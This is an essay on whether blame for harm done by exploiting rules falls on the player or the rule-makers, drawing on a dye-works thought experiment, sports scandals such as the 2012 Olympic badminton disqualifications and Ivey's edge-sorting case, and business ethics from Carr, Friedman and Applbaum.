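# Who Is to Blame When a Powerful Actor Exploits the Rules: the Player or the Rule-Makers?

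## The defence that the rules are to blame, not the player

People use the proverb "Don't hate the player; hate the game" to defend someone who has benefited, at other people's expense, from an arrangement he or she did not design. The earliest record in the *Dictionary of Modern Proverbs* (Doyle, Mieder and Shapiro, 2012) is a remark by the American football player Sean Gilbert, which the Chicago Sun-Times printed on 12 March 1992. Gilbert put the two halves in the opposite order. By 1998, a magazine profile of the actor Jamie Foxx had used the present order.

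The dispute behind the proverb arises when a company, an official or a private person does harm without breaking a rule. Some people blame whoever did the harm, while others blame those who wrote the rules, enforced them badly or did not change them once the harm was clear. People argue about this in sport, taxation, commerce and computer security, and lately in relation to the few companies that build the most capable AI models.

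### The parties, and what "responsible" means

A player is anyone who acts within a system of rules that they did not write alone, such as an athlete, a firm, a taxpayer, a hacker or an AI developer. A rule-maker is anyone with authority to write, change or enforce those rules, such as a sports federation, a software designer, a company board, a regulator or a legislature. Enforcers are the rule-makers whose job is to detect and penalise breaches, such as referees, tax inspectors and courts. The distinction matters because a badly drafted rule and a good rule that nobody enforces can lead to the same harm, but different people are at fault.

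An exploit is a move that the rules allow but that their designers did not intend and would not want. It follows the letter of the rule but defeats its spirit, the purpose the rule serves. The philosopher Joseph Heath writes in *An Adversarial Ethic for Business* (2007) that exploits commonly arise either because nobody who drafted the rules thought of the move or because a rule against it would be impossible to enforce.

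The word "responsible" causes trouble in these arguments because it has several meanings. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart separated them, and *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts his list to accidents that involve AI systems. Causal responsibility means only that someone's conduct was a cause of the outcome. It need not be the only cause or the main one, and the paper suggests testing whether the conduct was a necessary element in some set of conditions that together sufficed for the outcome. Moral responsibility, in the sense that matters most here, means deserving blame for what one did or failed to do. Legal liability means that the law can impose a sanction, and for a victim the important one is usually an order to pay compensation. Role-responsibility consists of the tasks and duties that come with a position. It often concerns future duties,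 and can include a duty to help put something right that a person can have without being at fault.

An invented case shows that the person who causes a harm, the person who deserves blame, the person who owes compensation and the person with a duty to fix the problem can be four different people. A dye works discharges waste into a river. Its permit limits the amount of dye in each litre of waste water but not the number of litres. The manager works out that the plant can discharge ten times as much dye as before by diluting the waste with clean water, and knows that there is a fish farm downstream. A newly hired operator, who does not know what is in the tank, opens the valve on the manager's instructions, and the fish die.

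The operator caused the fish's deaths but deserves no blame for them. The manager is the obvious person to blame, but the dispute is about whether the permit is a defence. The owner of the works was abroad and knew nothing, but owes the fish farmer compensation if local law makes owners liable for damage from their discharges regardless of fault. The new head of the river authority started a week after the fish died and neither caused the harm nor did anything wrong, but still has a duty to rewrite the permit.

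The wording of the permit was also a cause by the test of a necessary element, since a cap on total volume would have kept the fish alive. "The rules caused it" and "the manager caused it" are both true, so neither side can settle the argument by pointing to causes. Porter and colleagues count regulators and certification bodies, along with designers, operators and firms, among the actors who can be responsible for an accident, so asking what the river authority is responsible for is not in itself evasive.

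### How incentives produce harm without malice

The manager may exploit the gap in the permit without wishing the fish farmer any harm. Suppose two dye works, A and B, hold the same permit, draw water from the same river and sell to the same customers. Each can hold back and treat its waste properly, or exploit the gap. If both hold back, each does reasonably well and scores 2. If both exploit the gap, neither can undercut the other and both have to draw dirtier water, so each scores 1. If only one exploits it, that one undercuts the other and scores 3, and the one that held back scores 0. In the table, A's score comes first in each cell.

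| | B holds back | B exploits |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A exploits | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A scores 2 by holding back and 3 by exploiting. If B exploits, A scores 0 by holding back and 1 by exploiting. Exploiting is therefore A's best move whatever B does, by one point. B faces the same payoffs, so exploiting is its best move too. Both exploit and score 1 each, when they would have scored 2 each if both had held back.

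Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In Heath's example, two subway riders would each rather leave a newspaper on the seat than carry it to a bin, but both dislike riding in a dirty carriage.

The scores leave out the fish farmer, who loses whenever anyone exploits the permit. A race to the bottom is competition in which each player's best move leaves all of them, or outsiders, worse off. It can get worse in stages, as each response gives the other side a reason to go further. Heath illustrates this spiral with athletic training. If everyone trains for three hours a day, the less talented have a reason to train for four. The more talented then match them, and four hours becomes five. Once everyone trains equally, the most talented runner still wins, but all of them are training longer than before.

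Yet nobody wants to stop athletes from training. Societies set up some of these contests on purpose, because outsiders gain from them. Spectators get a better race. A price war between two sellers hurts both, but it benefits buyers and produces prices from which everyone else can judge how scarce a good is. Antitrust law even forbids the sellers from agreeing to stop. Heath calls a competition healthy when the benefits to outsiders outweigh the losses to the competitors, and unhealthy when they do not. Like training, one athlete's steroid use puts pressure on all the rest, but steroids damage the users' health in the long run.

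Healthy competition in a market can quickly become unhealthy. In 1994, shortly after Hungary privatised its food production, the country had an epidemic of lead poisoning, which doctors and scientists eventually traced to paprika. Manufacturers were improving its colour by mixing in ground-up old paint, which often contained lead, and once some did so, others had to follow or lose their place in the market. The practice was so common that officials ordered all paprika in the country off the shelves. For Heath, the rules determine whether competition is healthy, not the competitors' intentions, since competitors simply want to win in either case.

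A rule makes holding back the better choice when its penalty is larger than the gain from breaking it. In the table that gain is 1, whatever the rival does. Suppose the river authority caps the total discharge and fines any works that exceeds the cap 2 points. A works that exploits alone now scores 1 (3 minus 2), against 2 for holding back. If its rival also exploits, it scores −1 (1 minus 2), against 0 for holding back. Holding back is now better in both cases, so both works score 2 without paying a fine or improving in character.

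This arithmetic assumes that the authority catches every breach. If it catches only one in four, and firms weigh a fine by their chance of paying it, the fine must exceed 4 to have the same effect. Real penalties often fall short of this. Heath observes that they are sometimes so small compared with the possible gains that a firm seeking to maximise profit has reason to break the law.

Like a penalty, a norm can move players out of the bottom right-hand cell. The subway riders can follow a norm against littering, and Heath insists that such a norm is a real constraint, not disguised self-interest, because each rider would still do better by dropping the paper. The table therefore shows what players will do if they care only about their scores, but not whether doing it is permissible.

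### The defence in numbered steps

The rules-of-the-game defence is the argument that a player who stays within the rules is not to blame for the harm, and that the rule-makers are. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The move was within the rules.
2. A move within the rules of a competition is not wrong.
3. Holding back would have changed nothing, since a rival would have made the move.
4. The rule-makers could have foreseen and prevented the harm.
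5. So the blame is theirs and not the player's.

For the dye works, premise 1 is a plain matter of fact that can be checked against the permit. In other cases, it takes a lawyer to judge whether the premise is true. Heath cites the traders at the energy company Enron who gamed California's electricity market. An internal legal review concluded that one of their strategies "appears not to present any problems, other than a public-relations risk".

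Premise 2 is the main moral claim in this defence. The case for it is that competition could not work if ordinary moral rules fully applied. Nobody wants a footballer about to kick the winning goal to stop and ask how he would like it if the other team did that to him, or a petrol station owner to ask the same question before cutting prices. Some defenders of hard dealing go further and compare business to poker. Heath accepts that competitors are exempt from some everyday norms but thinks the exemption is narrow, covering tough bargaining and aggressive pricing but not gaming the rules. The defence therefore depends heavily on whether premise 2 covers every move that the letter of the rules allows, or only those that serve the purpose of the competition.

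Premise 3 is the replaceability argument, the claim that an act is excused because someone else would otherwise have done the same. The table lends it some support, since B still has every reason to exploit if A holds back. But in the dye case, the premise holds only if B's discharge alone would have killed the fish. Even if the premise is true, it may excuse the act without justifying it. An excused act is still wrong but deserves less blame, whereas a justified act is permissible. Heath allows that pressure from an unscrupulous rival may excuse a manager but denies that it can ever justify what the manager does.

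Premise 4 concerns the rule-makers. The river authority had the power to cap the volume, and anyone who read the permit with a dye works in mind might have noticed the gap. But "could have" implies means as well as foresight. Porter and colleagues hold that the duties of a role should be achievable given the holder's capabilities and the support available. For a river authority with two inspectors and four hundred permits, the duty to catch such gaps may not be achievable.

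The first two premises would clear the manager without blaming anyone else. The third is a fallback if the second fails. The fourth is that the rule-makers are to blame, which by itself does not clear the manager. To get from "the rule-makers are to blame" to "the player is not", the defence must assume that blame is a fixed quantity, so that any share assigned to one party reduces another's. Its users seldom state this assumption. Compensation does work this way, because the payments together need only cover the fish farmer's loss, and this may be why it seems natural to think of blame in the same way. If blame works differently, the manager and the authority could each be fully to blame for the same dead fish.

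The defence also assumes that the player did not influence the rules. If the dye works had spent the previous year persuading the authority to leave a volume cap out of the permit, premises 1 and 4 would still be true, but the manager could hardly rely on them. Firms do behave this way. Heath notes that the petroleum industry fought the ban on leaded petrol, and that American carmakers lobbied against mandatory seat belts, safety glass, catalytic converters and fuel economy standards. He calls such conduct doubly unethical, since the firms profited from a defect in the market and then spent money to preserve it.

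### The opposite view

The opposing view is simpler: people are responsible for whatever they knowingly do. The manager knew about the fish farm, could have treated the waste and chose not to. On this view, the permit explains why the manager isn't fined, but neither the permit nor B's willingness to do the same excuses the choice. The principle also applies to rule-makers. An official who knew that the permit had no volume cap, and left it that way, is responsible for that decision whatever the manager did afterwards.

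Most people judge conduct outside competitions this way. They wouldn't excuse someone for deceiving a friend just because no law forbids it. The view is harder to defend inside competitions. A petrol station owner who cuts prices knows that the station across the street will lose trade and may close, and a runner who trains for a fourth hour knows that others will lose because of it, but few people would blame either of them.

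Someone who holds the simple view can reply that a person may have to answer for an act without being at fault for it. The station owner has a good answer, since drivers get cheaper petrol. But the manager of the dye works can try the same answer, since diluting the waste made the dye cheaper for customers. The fish farmer will object that the price fell only because the farm bore part of the cost. Heath would agree, because he distinguishes a firm that lowers its costs from one that moves them onto somebody else. The manager can still reply that the permit was meant to settle who bears which costs.

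## Exploits and cheating in games: what counts as playing within the rules

Premise 1 of the defence, that the move was within the rules, can be disputed even in games, where it should be easiest to check because there is a rulebook, officials who apply it on the spot and a result that everyone can see. Philosophers of sport disagree about what the rules of a game consist of, so the same move can be within the rules on one account and outside them on another.

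### Three accounts of what the rules are

According to formalism, a game's only rules are the written ones. The best-known formalist is the philosopher Bernard Suits, who wrote *The Grasshopper* (1978). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Sport* (2020) explains that Suits found four elements in every game. The first is a goal that one can describe without mentioning the game, such as getting a ball into a hole. The second is the permitted means of reaching it. The third is a set of rules that exclude more efficient means, so a golfer may not carry the ball to the hole and drop it in. The fourth is that players accept these restrictions because the game could not exist without them. Suits summarized playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

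Suits concluded that nobody can really win a game by cheating. Winning a game requires playing it, and playing it requires obeying its rules, so a chess player who slips a knight onto a better square has stopped playing chess. This is more convincing for chess than for football, and MacRae (2023), in *Why the rules do not prohibit cheating in sports*, traces the difference to penalties. An illegal chess move is void, whereas a foul in football leads to a penalty and the match continues, because slower players in a contest of speed will always be tempted to hold faster ones. The penalty is meant to restore what the foul took away.

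Cheats can win at football. France kept Ireland out of the 2010 World Cup with the help of a handball by Thierry Henry, and an essay in The Philosophers' Magazine mocks the idea of telling the Irish players that they had qualified after all. Under the looser condition the essay proposes, people are still playing as long as they accept the referee's authority.

Formalists can reply that only some rules define the game, while others set the penalties and how play restarts. But these two kinds of rule are hard to separate. One handball by a defender is an ordinary foul, but if everyone handled the ball all the time, the game would no longer be football.

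Under formalism, an exploit is within the rules because no written rule forbids it. People who use the rules-of-the-game defence normally understand premise 1 this way. But a formalist has no guidance when a player makes a move the rule-makers never imagined, and no standard within the game for calling a rule bad.

Fred D'Agostino proposed a broader account in 1981, arguing that a game also has an ethos, the "unofficial, implicit conventions" by which players and officials apply the written rules. No law of football obliges a team to kick the ball out of play when someone is injured, but other players will rebuke anyone who carries on. The ethos can also excuse a breach. In basketball, everyone expects a team one point behind with twenty seconds left to foul on purpose to stop the clock. Customs differ between sports. Footballers steal a few yards at throw-ins and hardly anyone minds, whereas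 a golfer who secretly moves the ball to a better spot risks expulsion from the club as well as a two-stroke penalty.

On the ethos view, an exploit is within the rules if the people who play the game accept it. Critics object that a community can accept something vile, such as a convention of never passing the ball to a black player. William Morgan, who defends a version of the view, answers that people can criticise a sport's everyday conventions by appealing to its deeper ones, such as the amateur ideal of playing for love of the game. His critics ask what people could appeal to when criticising the deeper ones. The view also has trouble with new exploits, which may be so unfamiliar that nobody has a convention about them.

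Interpretivism avoids that problem. Its leading defenders, Robert Simon and J.S. Russell, borrowed the idea from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who held that judges should read the law in light of the principles that make sense of it. They argue that officials should likewise read a sport's rules to protect the skills the sport exists to test. Russell's example is an 1887 baseball game between Louisville and Brooklyn. The rules forbade base runners to interfere with fielders, but Reddy Mack of Louisville had just crossed home plate and was no longer a runner when he obstructed the Brooklyn catcher while a teammate ran home behind him. The umpire called the teammate out anyway. If the umpire had followed the letter of the rule, Russell writes, baseball would have turned into a "nine-inning-long wrestling match". Baseball's authorities later changed the rule to match the decision.

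Lopez Frias (2026) reports in *What Goals?* that interpretivism has become the dominant view among philosophers of sport, but he thinks its defenders fail to distinguish the goal players aim at, the point of the restrictions on them, and people's purposes in taking part. Others object that a principle such as "protect excellence" is too vague to settle a hard case. Mack also had a grievance, because the umpire in effect made a new rule after Mack had acted on the old one.

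| | An exploit | A deliberate foul | Cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formalism | Within the rules, because no written rule forbids it | On the strict version, not playing at all; on the looser one, a breach with a set penalty | Not playing, so the cheat cannot really win |
| Ethos view | Within the rules if the players' community accepts it | Acceptable where it is customary | A breach that the community does not tolerate |
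| Interpretivism | Outside the rules if it defeats what the sport tests | Depends on whether it spoils the test of skill | Wrong because it defeats the test, even if no written rule covers it |

### Four disputed matches

On 31 July 2012, four pairs in the women's badminton doubles at the London Olympics tried to lose. The Badminton World Federation had replaced a straight knockout with a group stage to give players more matches, but this meant that a pair could qualify early and then have a reason to lose. The world's second-ranked pair, from China, had unexpectedly lost earlier in the tournament, and whoever won Group A would meet them in the next round. The two pairs playing for first place in that group, one Chinese and one South Korean, had already qualified. According to the BBC's *Olympics badminton* (2012), the longest rally of their first game lasted four shots. The Koreans won in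 23 minutes while the crowd jeered. Later that evening, a second South Korean pair and an Indonesian pair played much the same way, because the winners of their group would face the Chinese pair who had just lost.

The rules of play don't forbid a bad serve, but the Badminton World Federation also had a code of conduct for players. The federation's statement from the next day, *London 2012* (2012), lists "not using one's best efforts to win a match" as one of the charges. The federation disqualified all four pairs. So if the code counts as part of the rules, Premise 1 was false even on a formalist reading.

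The Korean coach blamed the Chinese for starting it. Yu Yang, one of the Chinese players, said she and her partner were saving their energy. When she announced that she was giving up the sport, DW quoted her telling the federation, "You have heartlessly shattered our dreams". Some players blamed the group format, and a writer in The Conversation thought the federation's draw was partly to blame. The Associated Press' *Badminton reacts to scandal with draw change* (2012) reports that the Chinese coach, Li Yongbo, first apologised and then said he had been taking advantage of the rules.

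South Korea banned its players and two coaches for life, then cut the bans on appeal to six months for the players and two years for the coaches. The federation found that it could not legally punish any coaches, so it amended its code to cover them in future. That November it also changed the format, starting with the 2016 Games. It kept the group stage but added a second draw to decide whom each runner-up met, so a pair could no longer choose its next opponent by losing on purpose. The federation both punished the players and changed the format, and it never conceded that the old format excused them. It even called that format a success in terms of exposure.

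The second case involved a much stranger rule. In January 1994 Barbados played Grenada in a qualifying match for football's Caribbean Cup. The organisers had decided that no match could end in a draw, and that the first goal in extra time would win the match and count as two. Barbados needed to win by two goals to reach the finals, and led 2–0 until Grenada scored in the 83rd minute. At 2–1, Barbados could try to score again in the few minutes left, against a team that only had to defend. It could also score an own goal to make it 2–2 and get a full period of extra time, in which one goal would give it the margin it needed.

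Barbados scored the own goal. Grenada's players then worked out that a goal at either end would send them through, since they would advance even if they lost by one, and the Barbadians spent the last minutes of normal time defending both goals. Barbados held on, scored in extra time and won 4–2. Grenada's coach said he felt cheated, but directed his anger at whoever had devised the rule. Nobody punished Barbados. The double-counting goal did not last, and in 2004 football's lawmakers abandoned all sudden-death goals.

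In cricket, a batter scores six by hitting the ball over the boundary without letting it bounce. On 1 February 1981, New Zealand needed six from the last ball to tie a one-day match against Australia in Melbourne. The Australian captain, Greg Chappell, told his brother Trevor to roll the ball underarm along the ground, which made a six practically impossible. The laws allowed it. New Zealand's prime minister called it "the most disgusting incident I can recall in the history of cricket", and many Australians were ashamed of it too. The result stood and neither brother received a ban, but the authorities soon outlawed underarm bowling in one-day internationals.

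The fourth player broke a rule in full view. In the last minute of extra time in a 2010 World Cup quarter-final, with the score at 1–1, Uruguay's Luis Suárez used his hands on the goal line to block a Ghanaian header that was going in. The referee sent him off and gave Ghana a penalty, which hit the crossbar, and Uruguay won the shoot-out. Suárez was suspended for the semi-final. Ghanaians called him a cheat, while many Uruguayans called him a hero. He said in his defence that he had taken his punishment and that he wasn't the one who had missed the penalty.

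Penalties compensate only roughly for fouls. A basketball player fouled while shooting gets two free throws, which is too much if her shot would have missed, and too little if it would have gone in and she misses the free throws. MacRae holds that a deliberate foul can become cheating when the compensation falls short and the shortfall helps the fouler's team win. Suárez's handball denied Ghana a near-certain goal and gave them a penalty kick, which professionals miss about one time in four, so by this standard he cheated. This result is awkward, however, because it seems to depend on what happened after the foul. If Ghana had scored from the penalty, the same handball would have been only a foul.

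Football's lawmakers could have responded by awarding a goal in such cases, much as rugby referees can award a penalty try, but they left the rule alone. MacRae points out a good reason for not changing it: if some fouls earned a goal outright, attackers would put their effort into diving instead of shooting. A rule-maker who leaves a gap open may have concluded that closing it would do more harm than leaving it.

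### Why the verdicts differ

Punishment followed the written rules fairly closely. Officials punished the badminton pairs and Suárez, who broke a written rule, but not Barbados or the Chappells, who broke none. Blame followed a different pattern, since almost everyone condemned the Chappells, who had kept to the laws, while people disagreed about Suárez, who had broken one.

The ethos view accounts for that contrast. The essay in The Philosophers' Magazine suggests that footballers can accept a player who takes a red card to stop a goal, but not one who gets it for a tackle that breaks a leg. Cricketers did not accept the underarm ball in the same way. Interpretivists can explain the reaction to the Chappells, since a ball that nobody can hit for six removes the test of batting just when the match depends on it. But blocking a shot by hand also defeats the skill that football tests, so interpretivists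 have more trouble explaining why anyone forgave Suárez.

Barbados and the badminton pairs are harder to tell apart, since both gave something away on purpose to do better in a tournament. Suits called people who follow a game's rules without trying to win "triflers", and did not count them as genuine players. The badminton pairs seem to fit that description in Tuesday's match, but not in the Olympic tournament as a whole, which they were trying very hard to win. Lopez Frias notes that players in a larger competition may sensibly aim to draw or lose a particular match.

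The two cases still differ in two ways. After the own goal, Barbados and Grenada fought to the end for opposite results, so spectators still had a contest to watch, if a bizarre one, whereas at Wembley Arena both sides wanted to lose. Barbados was also minutes from elimination, while the badminton pairs had already qualified and risked only a hard opponent in the next round. The Christian Science Monitor's *Olympics* raises the comparison with basketball teams that rest their best players in a last group game. Such a team is also looking ahead, but the players it fields are trying to win. People seem to have objected to the badminton pairs more for faking a contest than for planning for the next round.

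### A gambler who thought he was not cheating

These verdicts depended little on what the player sincerely believed about the move, but Phil Ivey's case raised that question. Ivey, an American professional gambler, won about £7.7 million over two days in August 2012 at Crockfords, a London casino. He was playing Punto Banco, a form of baccarat in which gamblers bet on which of two hands will come closer to nine. It is normally a game of pure chance in which the casino has an advantage of a little over 1%.

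Ivey reversed the odds by a method called edge-sorting. The pattern on the backs of the cards was off-centre by a fraction of a millimetre, so one long edge looked different from the other. His companion, Cheung Yin Sun, asked the croupier to turn some cards differently from others as she exposed them, supposedly to change their luck. The croupier did so without knowing why, and the valuable sevens, eights and nines ended up facing one way and the rest the other. Ivey had arranged to keep the same cards if he won, and a machine shuffled them without rotating any. He could then tell from the edge of the next card whether it was likely to be a high one. Played perfectly, the method gave him an advantage of about 6.5% over the casino.

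Crockfords worked out what had happened, returned Ivey's stake of £1 million and refused to pay his winnings, so he sued. In *Ivey v Genting Casinos UK Limited*, the trial judge, Mitting (2014), found that Ivey was a truthful witness who was genuinely convinced that he had not cheated. Mitting also rejected the casino's argument that nobody had really been playing Punto Banco, because the croupier had dealt the cards in the prescribed order and the casino's odds were unchanged. Although Ivey had kept to the letter of the rules, Mitting held that he had cheated by using the croupier as an unwitting tool to gain knowledge that neither side is meant to have.

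The ethos view would have been little help to the judge. One expert had asked seven large British casino operators about edge-sorting. Four called it cheating, two said it was not legitimate, and one saw nothing wrong with it. Another had informally asked hundreds of people, and most thought it was not cheating. Mitting found no generally accepted view and decided that the court had to apply an objective standard.

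Mitting also addressed an argument very similar to premise 4. The casino could easily have protected itself, for example by covering the edge of the next card or by using each set of cards only once. He called this "immaterial" because a casino can take simple precautions against both cheating and fair play, so their availability does not show which one it faced.

Ivey lost again, by two judges to one in the Court of Appeal and then unanimously in the Supreme Court. His lawyers argued that cheating requires dishonesty and that a man who sincerely thinks his method is legitimate is not dishonest. Hughes (2017), in *Ivey (Appellant) v Genting Casinos (UK) Ltd t/a Crockfords (Respondent)*, answered that a runner who trips an opponent is plainly cheating, though few people would call it dishonest. He asked instead whether the move was "objectively improper", given the nature of the game and its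 formal or informal rules. Hughes thought a gambler who merely noticed a difference between the cards might not be cheating, but Ivey "took positive steps to fix the deck" in a game that depends on chance.

So a person can cheat while sincerely believing he is not. Sincerity may still affect how harshly to judge him, but Ivey's was limited, because he knew that the croupier did not understand what she was doing and that she would have stopped if she had. Bluffing at poker also relies on deception, but an opponent who sees through a bluff calls it and keeps playing.

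In *Cheaters Never Prosper?*, Hemmingsen (2020) defends nearly the opposite position. A game of pure chance tests no skill, so there is no test for cheating to spoil. Hemmingsen argues that when someone plays such a game only for the money, winning the prize is the only purpose left to guide how the rules are interpreted, so tricking the casino into paying is part of the game even though it breaks the rules. Hughes instead took the purpose of Punto Banco to be that neither side can know the next card. Ivey might have failed even on Hemmingsen's terms, because the casino saw through the trick before it paid.

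### When software enforces the rules

In a video game, the software enforces most of the rules, so a player who exploits a flaw in it can claim that the game allowed the move. This argument is formalism applied to the code instead of a written rulebook.

In *Good Violence, Bad Violence*, Nguyen and Zagal (2016) ask who sets the standards of conduct in online games. In EVE Online, players often swindle and betray each other, and the developer advises them to trust no one. Other developers ban such conduct and enforce the ban, which suggests that developers set the standards. But a researcher named Myers once played an online character who followed the norms of the game's fictional world and deliberately ignored the norms players had set among themselves. The operators never punished him, yet the other players clearly felt that he had done wrong.

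Nguyen and Zagal think that neither the developer nor the community has final authority over what counts as acceptable play. In their view, trying to defeat an opponent is good for that opponent when they have consented to the contest and the attack provides the kind of struggle they came for. An expert who seeks out beginners to crush fails the second condition, even if the beginners agreed to play and the software allowed the match.

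Some communities decide in their own rules whether an exploit is allowed. Speedrunners, who compete to finish a game in the shortest time, often keep separate rankings for runs with and without glitches, so a trick that counts as skill in one ranking is cheating in the other. Developers can often fix a flaw for every player at once. This affects the argument about blame, because a developer who has known about an exploit for months without fixing it has given players some reason to think it is acceptable.

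Rule-makers can also write an exploit into the rules. Baseball pitchers facing a dangerous batter may deliberately throw wide, which lets the batter walk to first base but denies him the chance to hit. Baseball's authorities have since made this easier by letting a team signal for the walk without throwing a pitch. Yuen (2021), in *A Squid Meta-Game Rule*, concedes that the move is within the rules but still thinks it is unfair, because it breaks what he calls a meta-rule of all games, that players should be able to affect the outcome.

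### How far games are a guide

Barbados had the best claim to the rules-of-the-game defence. The rule was absurd, the team would almost certainly have been eliminated if it had not exploited it, and its opponents could exploit the same rule in reply. Few exploits meet all these conditions, and in the other disputes people judged the player by custom or the purpose of the game as well as by the written rules. They also expected the rule-makers to fix a bad rule once it was exposed. The rule-makers in badminton and cricket did so, but this did not clear the players of blame.

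Exploiting the rules is easier to excuse in games than in most other competitions. Players choose to enter and know roughly what opponents may do to them, while the fish farmer downstream of the dye works never agreed to take part. The stakes are also usually limited. Nguyen and Zagal observe that beating someone at chess ruins that person's plans for the game but not their marriage or career. Outsiders seldom suffer much either, and the spectators at Wembley Arena lost only an evening and the price of a ticket. If even players must do more than obey the letter of the rules, a firm that harms people who never agreed to compete seems to have a weaker excuse.

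But the spirit of a rule is also unusually easy to identify in games. Everyone at an Olympic badminton match knows that both sides should be trying to win, whereas the river authority, the manager of the dye works and the fish farmer might well disagree about what the discharge permit was for.

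## Business as a game: whether permission under the rules makes conduct right

In 1968 Albert Carr argued in the Harvard Business Review that people should judge an executive's conduct the way they judge a poker player's. His article, "Is Business Bluffing Ethical?", defends premise 2, that a move within the rules of a competition is not wrong. Kirkpatrick (2002), who disputes all the article's main premises in *A Critique of “Is Business Bluffing Ethical?”*, says that many business ethics textbooks have reprinted it.

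### Carr's poker argument

The argument has six steps:

1. Executives often have to mislead people, by misstating facts, concealing them or exaggerating.
2. Most people in business accept this as normal.
3. An executive who refuses to bluff is "at a heavy disadvantage".
4. A game has its own ethics, so nobody should think worse of a poker player for bluffing a friend out of the rewards of a good hand.
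5. Business has the impersonal character of a game, and its rules are the laws of the land.
6. So an executive who bluffs within the law does nothing wrong.

Steps 1 to 3 describe how business works, and they could all be true without making deception permissible. Honesty is often expensive, but a set of teaching notes on the article, *Albert Carr “Is Business Bluffing Ethical?”*, points out that surviving in business is very different from succeeding in it. An executive who would go bankrupt by telling the truth has a better excuse than one who would only earn less.

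Kirkpatrick doubts even step 1. Carr counts concealment as deception, so for him a buyer who keeps quiet about the most he would pay is deceiving the seller. Kirkpatrick replies that the seller has no right to know the buyer's limit, so keeping it private is not dishonest. But Kirkpatrick also allows the buyer to lie about his limit in self-defence when the seller tries to get him to reveal it by bluffing, and this permits some of the bluffing that Carr was defending.

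The moral argument depends mainly on steps 4 and 5. Carr wrote, as Lee quotes him in *Albert Carr on Business Ethics*, that nobody expects people to play poker on "the ethical principles preached in churches". That is true of poker, but *Of Dice and Men* objects that Carr moves from poker to games in general, when bluffing belongs to only some games. Chess players, for example, cannot hide their pieces. Even if business is a game, a defender of Carr still has to show that it is one like poker, where bluffing is part of the play.

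Carr also applied the argument well beyond bargaining. In one of his examples, a sales representative gives money to a political candidate he doesn't support because a client who provides almost half his sales favours that candidate. Carr accepts the donation as legal and therefore part of the game. Kirkpatrick calls it cowardice. The donation also affects an election, and most of the voters have no part in the deal between the representative and his client.

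Some defenders of the comparison between business and games make a more limited claim. The philosopher Chris Surprenant sees business as a game and defends strategic fouls in sport, but he expects business people to use the rules to their advantage only "within appropriate ethical bounds". Those bounds must come at least partly from outside the rules, since otherwise the phrase would be redundant.

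### What Friedman meant by the rules of the game

The economist Milton Friedman also wrote that business should stay within "the rules of the game", which many people take to mean the law. *The Social Responsibility of Business is to Increase its Profits* (Friedman, 1970) starts from the fact that a corporate executive is an employee of the owners. If the executive spends more on reducing pollution than the law requires or the company's interests justify, he is spending other people's money, whether it comes from the owners' profits, the customers' prices or the employees' wages. Friedman compares this to levying a tax and deciding how to spend it, though nobody elected the executive to do either. He argues that people who want less pollution should persuade their fellow citizens and change the law.

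But Friedman limits the pursuit of profit by the basic rules of society, "both those embodied in law and those embodied in ethical custom". In the essay's last sentence, he defines staying within the rules of the game as open and free competition "without deception or fraud". Much of what Carr defended would therefore break Friedman's rules even where it was legal.

Readers often miss Friedman's clause about the rules of the game. Elrick and Thies (2018), in *The Social Responsibility of Business*, searched academic websites and found 4,980 results for the essay's headline but only 416 for the clause. Heath makes a similar mistake in his 2023 book. Mejia and Mass (2024), in *Joseph Heath’s Ethics for Capitalists*, report that he groups Friedman with Carr as thinking that business ethics requires only obeying the law.

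Friedman's qualification doesn't settle whether the dye works acted wrongly. The manager deceived nobody and the permit allowed the discharge, so it could only have violated ethical custom. Friedman doesn't say which customs count, and his example of pollution suggests he would not have expected the manager to treat the waste at the owner's expense. His argument applies less to the owner, because a proprietor who cuts his profits for the sake of others is spending his own money, and Friedman doesn't object to that.

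The appeal to democracy also works only if citizens can get the law changed, which is harder when the firm lobbies against them.

### Expecting a tactic is not consenting to it

Poker players choose to play and can leave when they like, but most people have to earn a living and buy food, so they can't take Carr's advice to get out of the kitchen if they dislike the heat. Poker players also know and accept the rules, whereas it is far from clear that employees and customers have accepted Carr's. *Of Dice and Men* reports a related objection by Norman Gillespie that people subject to the rules of business should be able to shape them. Business also affects people who take no part in it, as the dye trade affects the fish farmer.

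A defender could reply that everyone knows how business works, so people who deal with a firm anyway have agreed to be treated accordingly. The political philosopher Arthur Applbaum (2000) argues in *Ethics for Adversaries* that when people have poor alternatives, expecting a practice does not mean consenting to it. Heath quotes his example of a used-car buyer who expects the dealer to deceive her about the car's defects. She may need a car to get to work, and every dealer in town may behave the same way. The dealer has no right to lie to her just because she suspects he will, even if her suspicion is a reason to bring a mechanic.

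Philosophers still argue about consent in negotiation, the part of business that most resembles poker. *Lying about Reservation Prices in Business Negotiation* reports Sherwood's 2021 argument that consent to lying cannot be part of a meaningful negotiation. The paper defends some lies about a reservation price, the worst price at which someone would still make the deal, by appealing to assumption of risk instead. A natural reading is that experienced negotiators accept the risk of such lies without agreeing to them. This defense may work for two property developers negotiating over a site, but a family buying paprika in Budapest in 1994 did not know there was a risk.

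### Why a role does not make a wrong right

Applbaum argues more broadly against the claim that a professional role permits what would otherwise be wrong. His first case is Charles-Henri Sanson, the executioner of Paris, who served Louis XVI for years and then executed him for the Revolution. Sanson later executed the members of each defeated faction in turn. Applbaum finds that the arguments Sanson could have made in his defense closely resemble the ones lawyers, politicians and business executives use.

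One of these arguments is that the role changes what the act is, so a lawyer who deliberately creates a false belief is "advocating", not lying. By the same reasoning, the manager of the dye works was "operating within a discharge permit". Applbaum answers that an act that fits a new description still fits the old one. The manager was killing someone else's fish even though he had a permit.

Another defence is that the professional acts for somebody else. Applbaum imagines a country called Roland, where everyone is the trustee of another person's advantage and nobody pursues their own. Its citizens deceive and poison one another just as much as selfish people would, but think themselves virtuous because they are doing their duty to their clients. Applbaum holds that a promise to wrong a third person has no moral force. This is a problem for anyone who uses Friedman's argument to excuse harm,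 because if the owner of the dye works may not kill the fish, hiring a manager to do it does not make it permissible.

Applbaum also writes that "actions that are not wrong to allow might be wrong to do". The river authority might have had good reasons not to cap the volume of waste, such as the cost of installing and checking meters, but those reasons don't show that the manager may discharge as much as he likes. If Applbaum is right, premise 2 fails as a general claim, because permission under the rules can reflect the limits of rule-making rather than a judgment that the conduct is acceptable.

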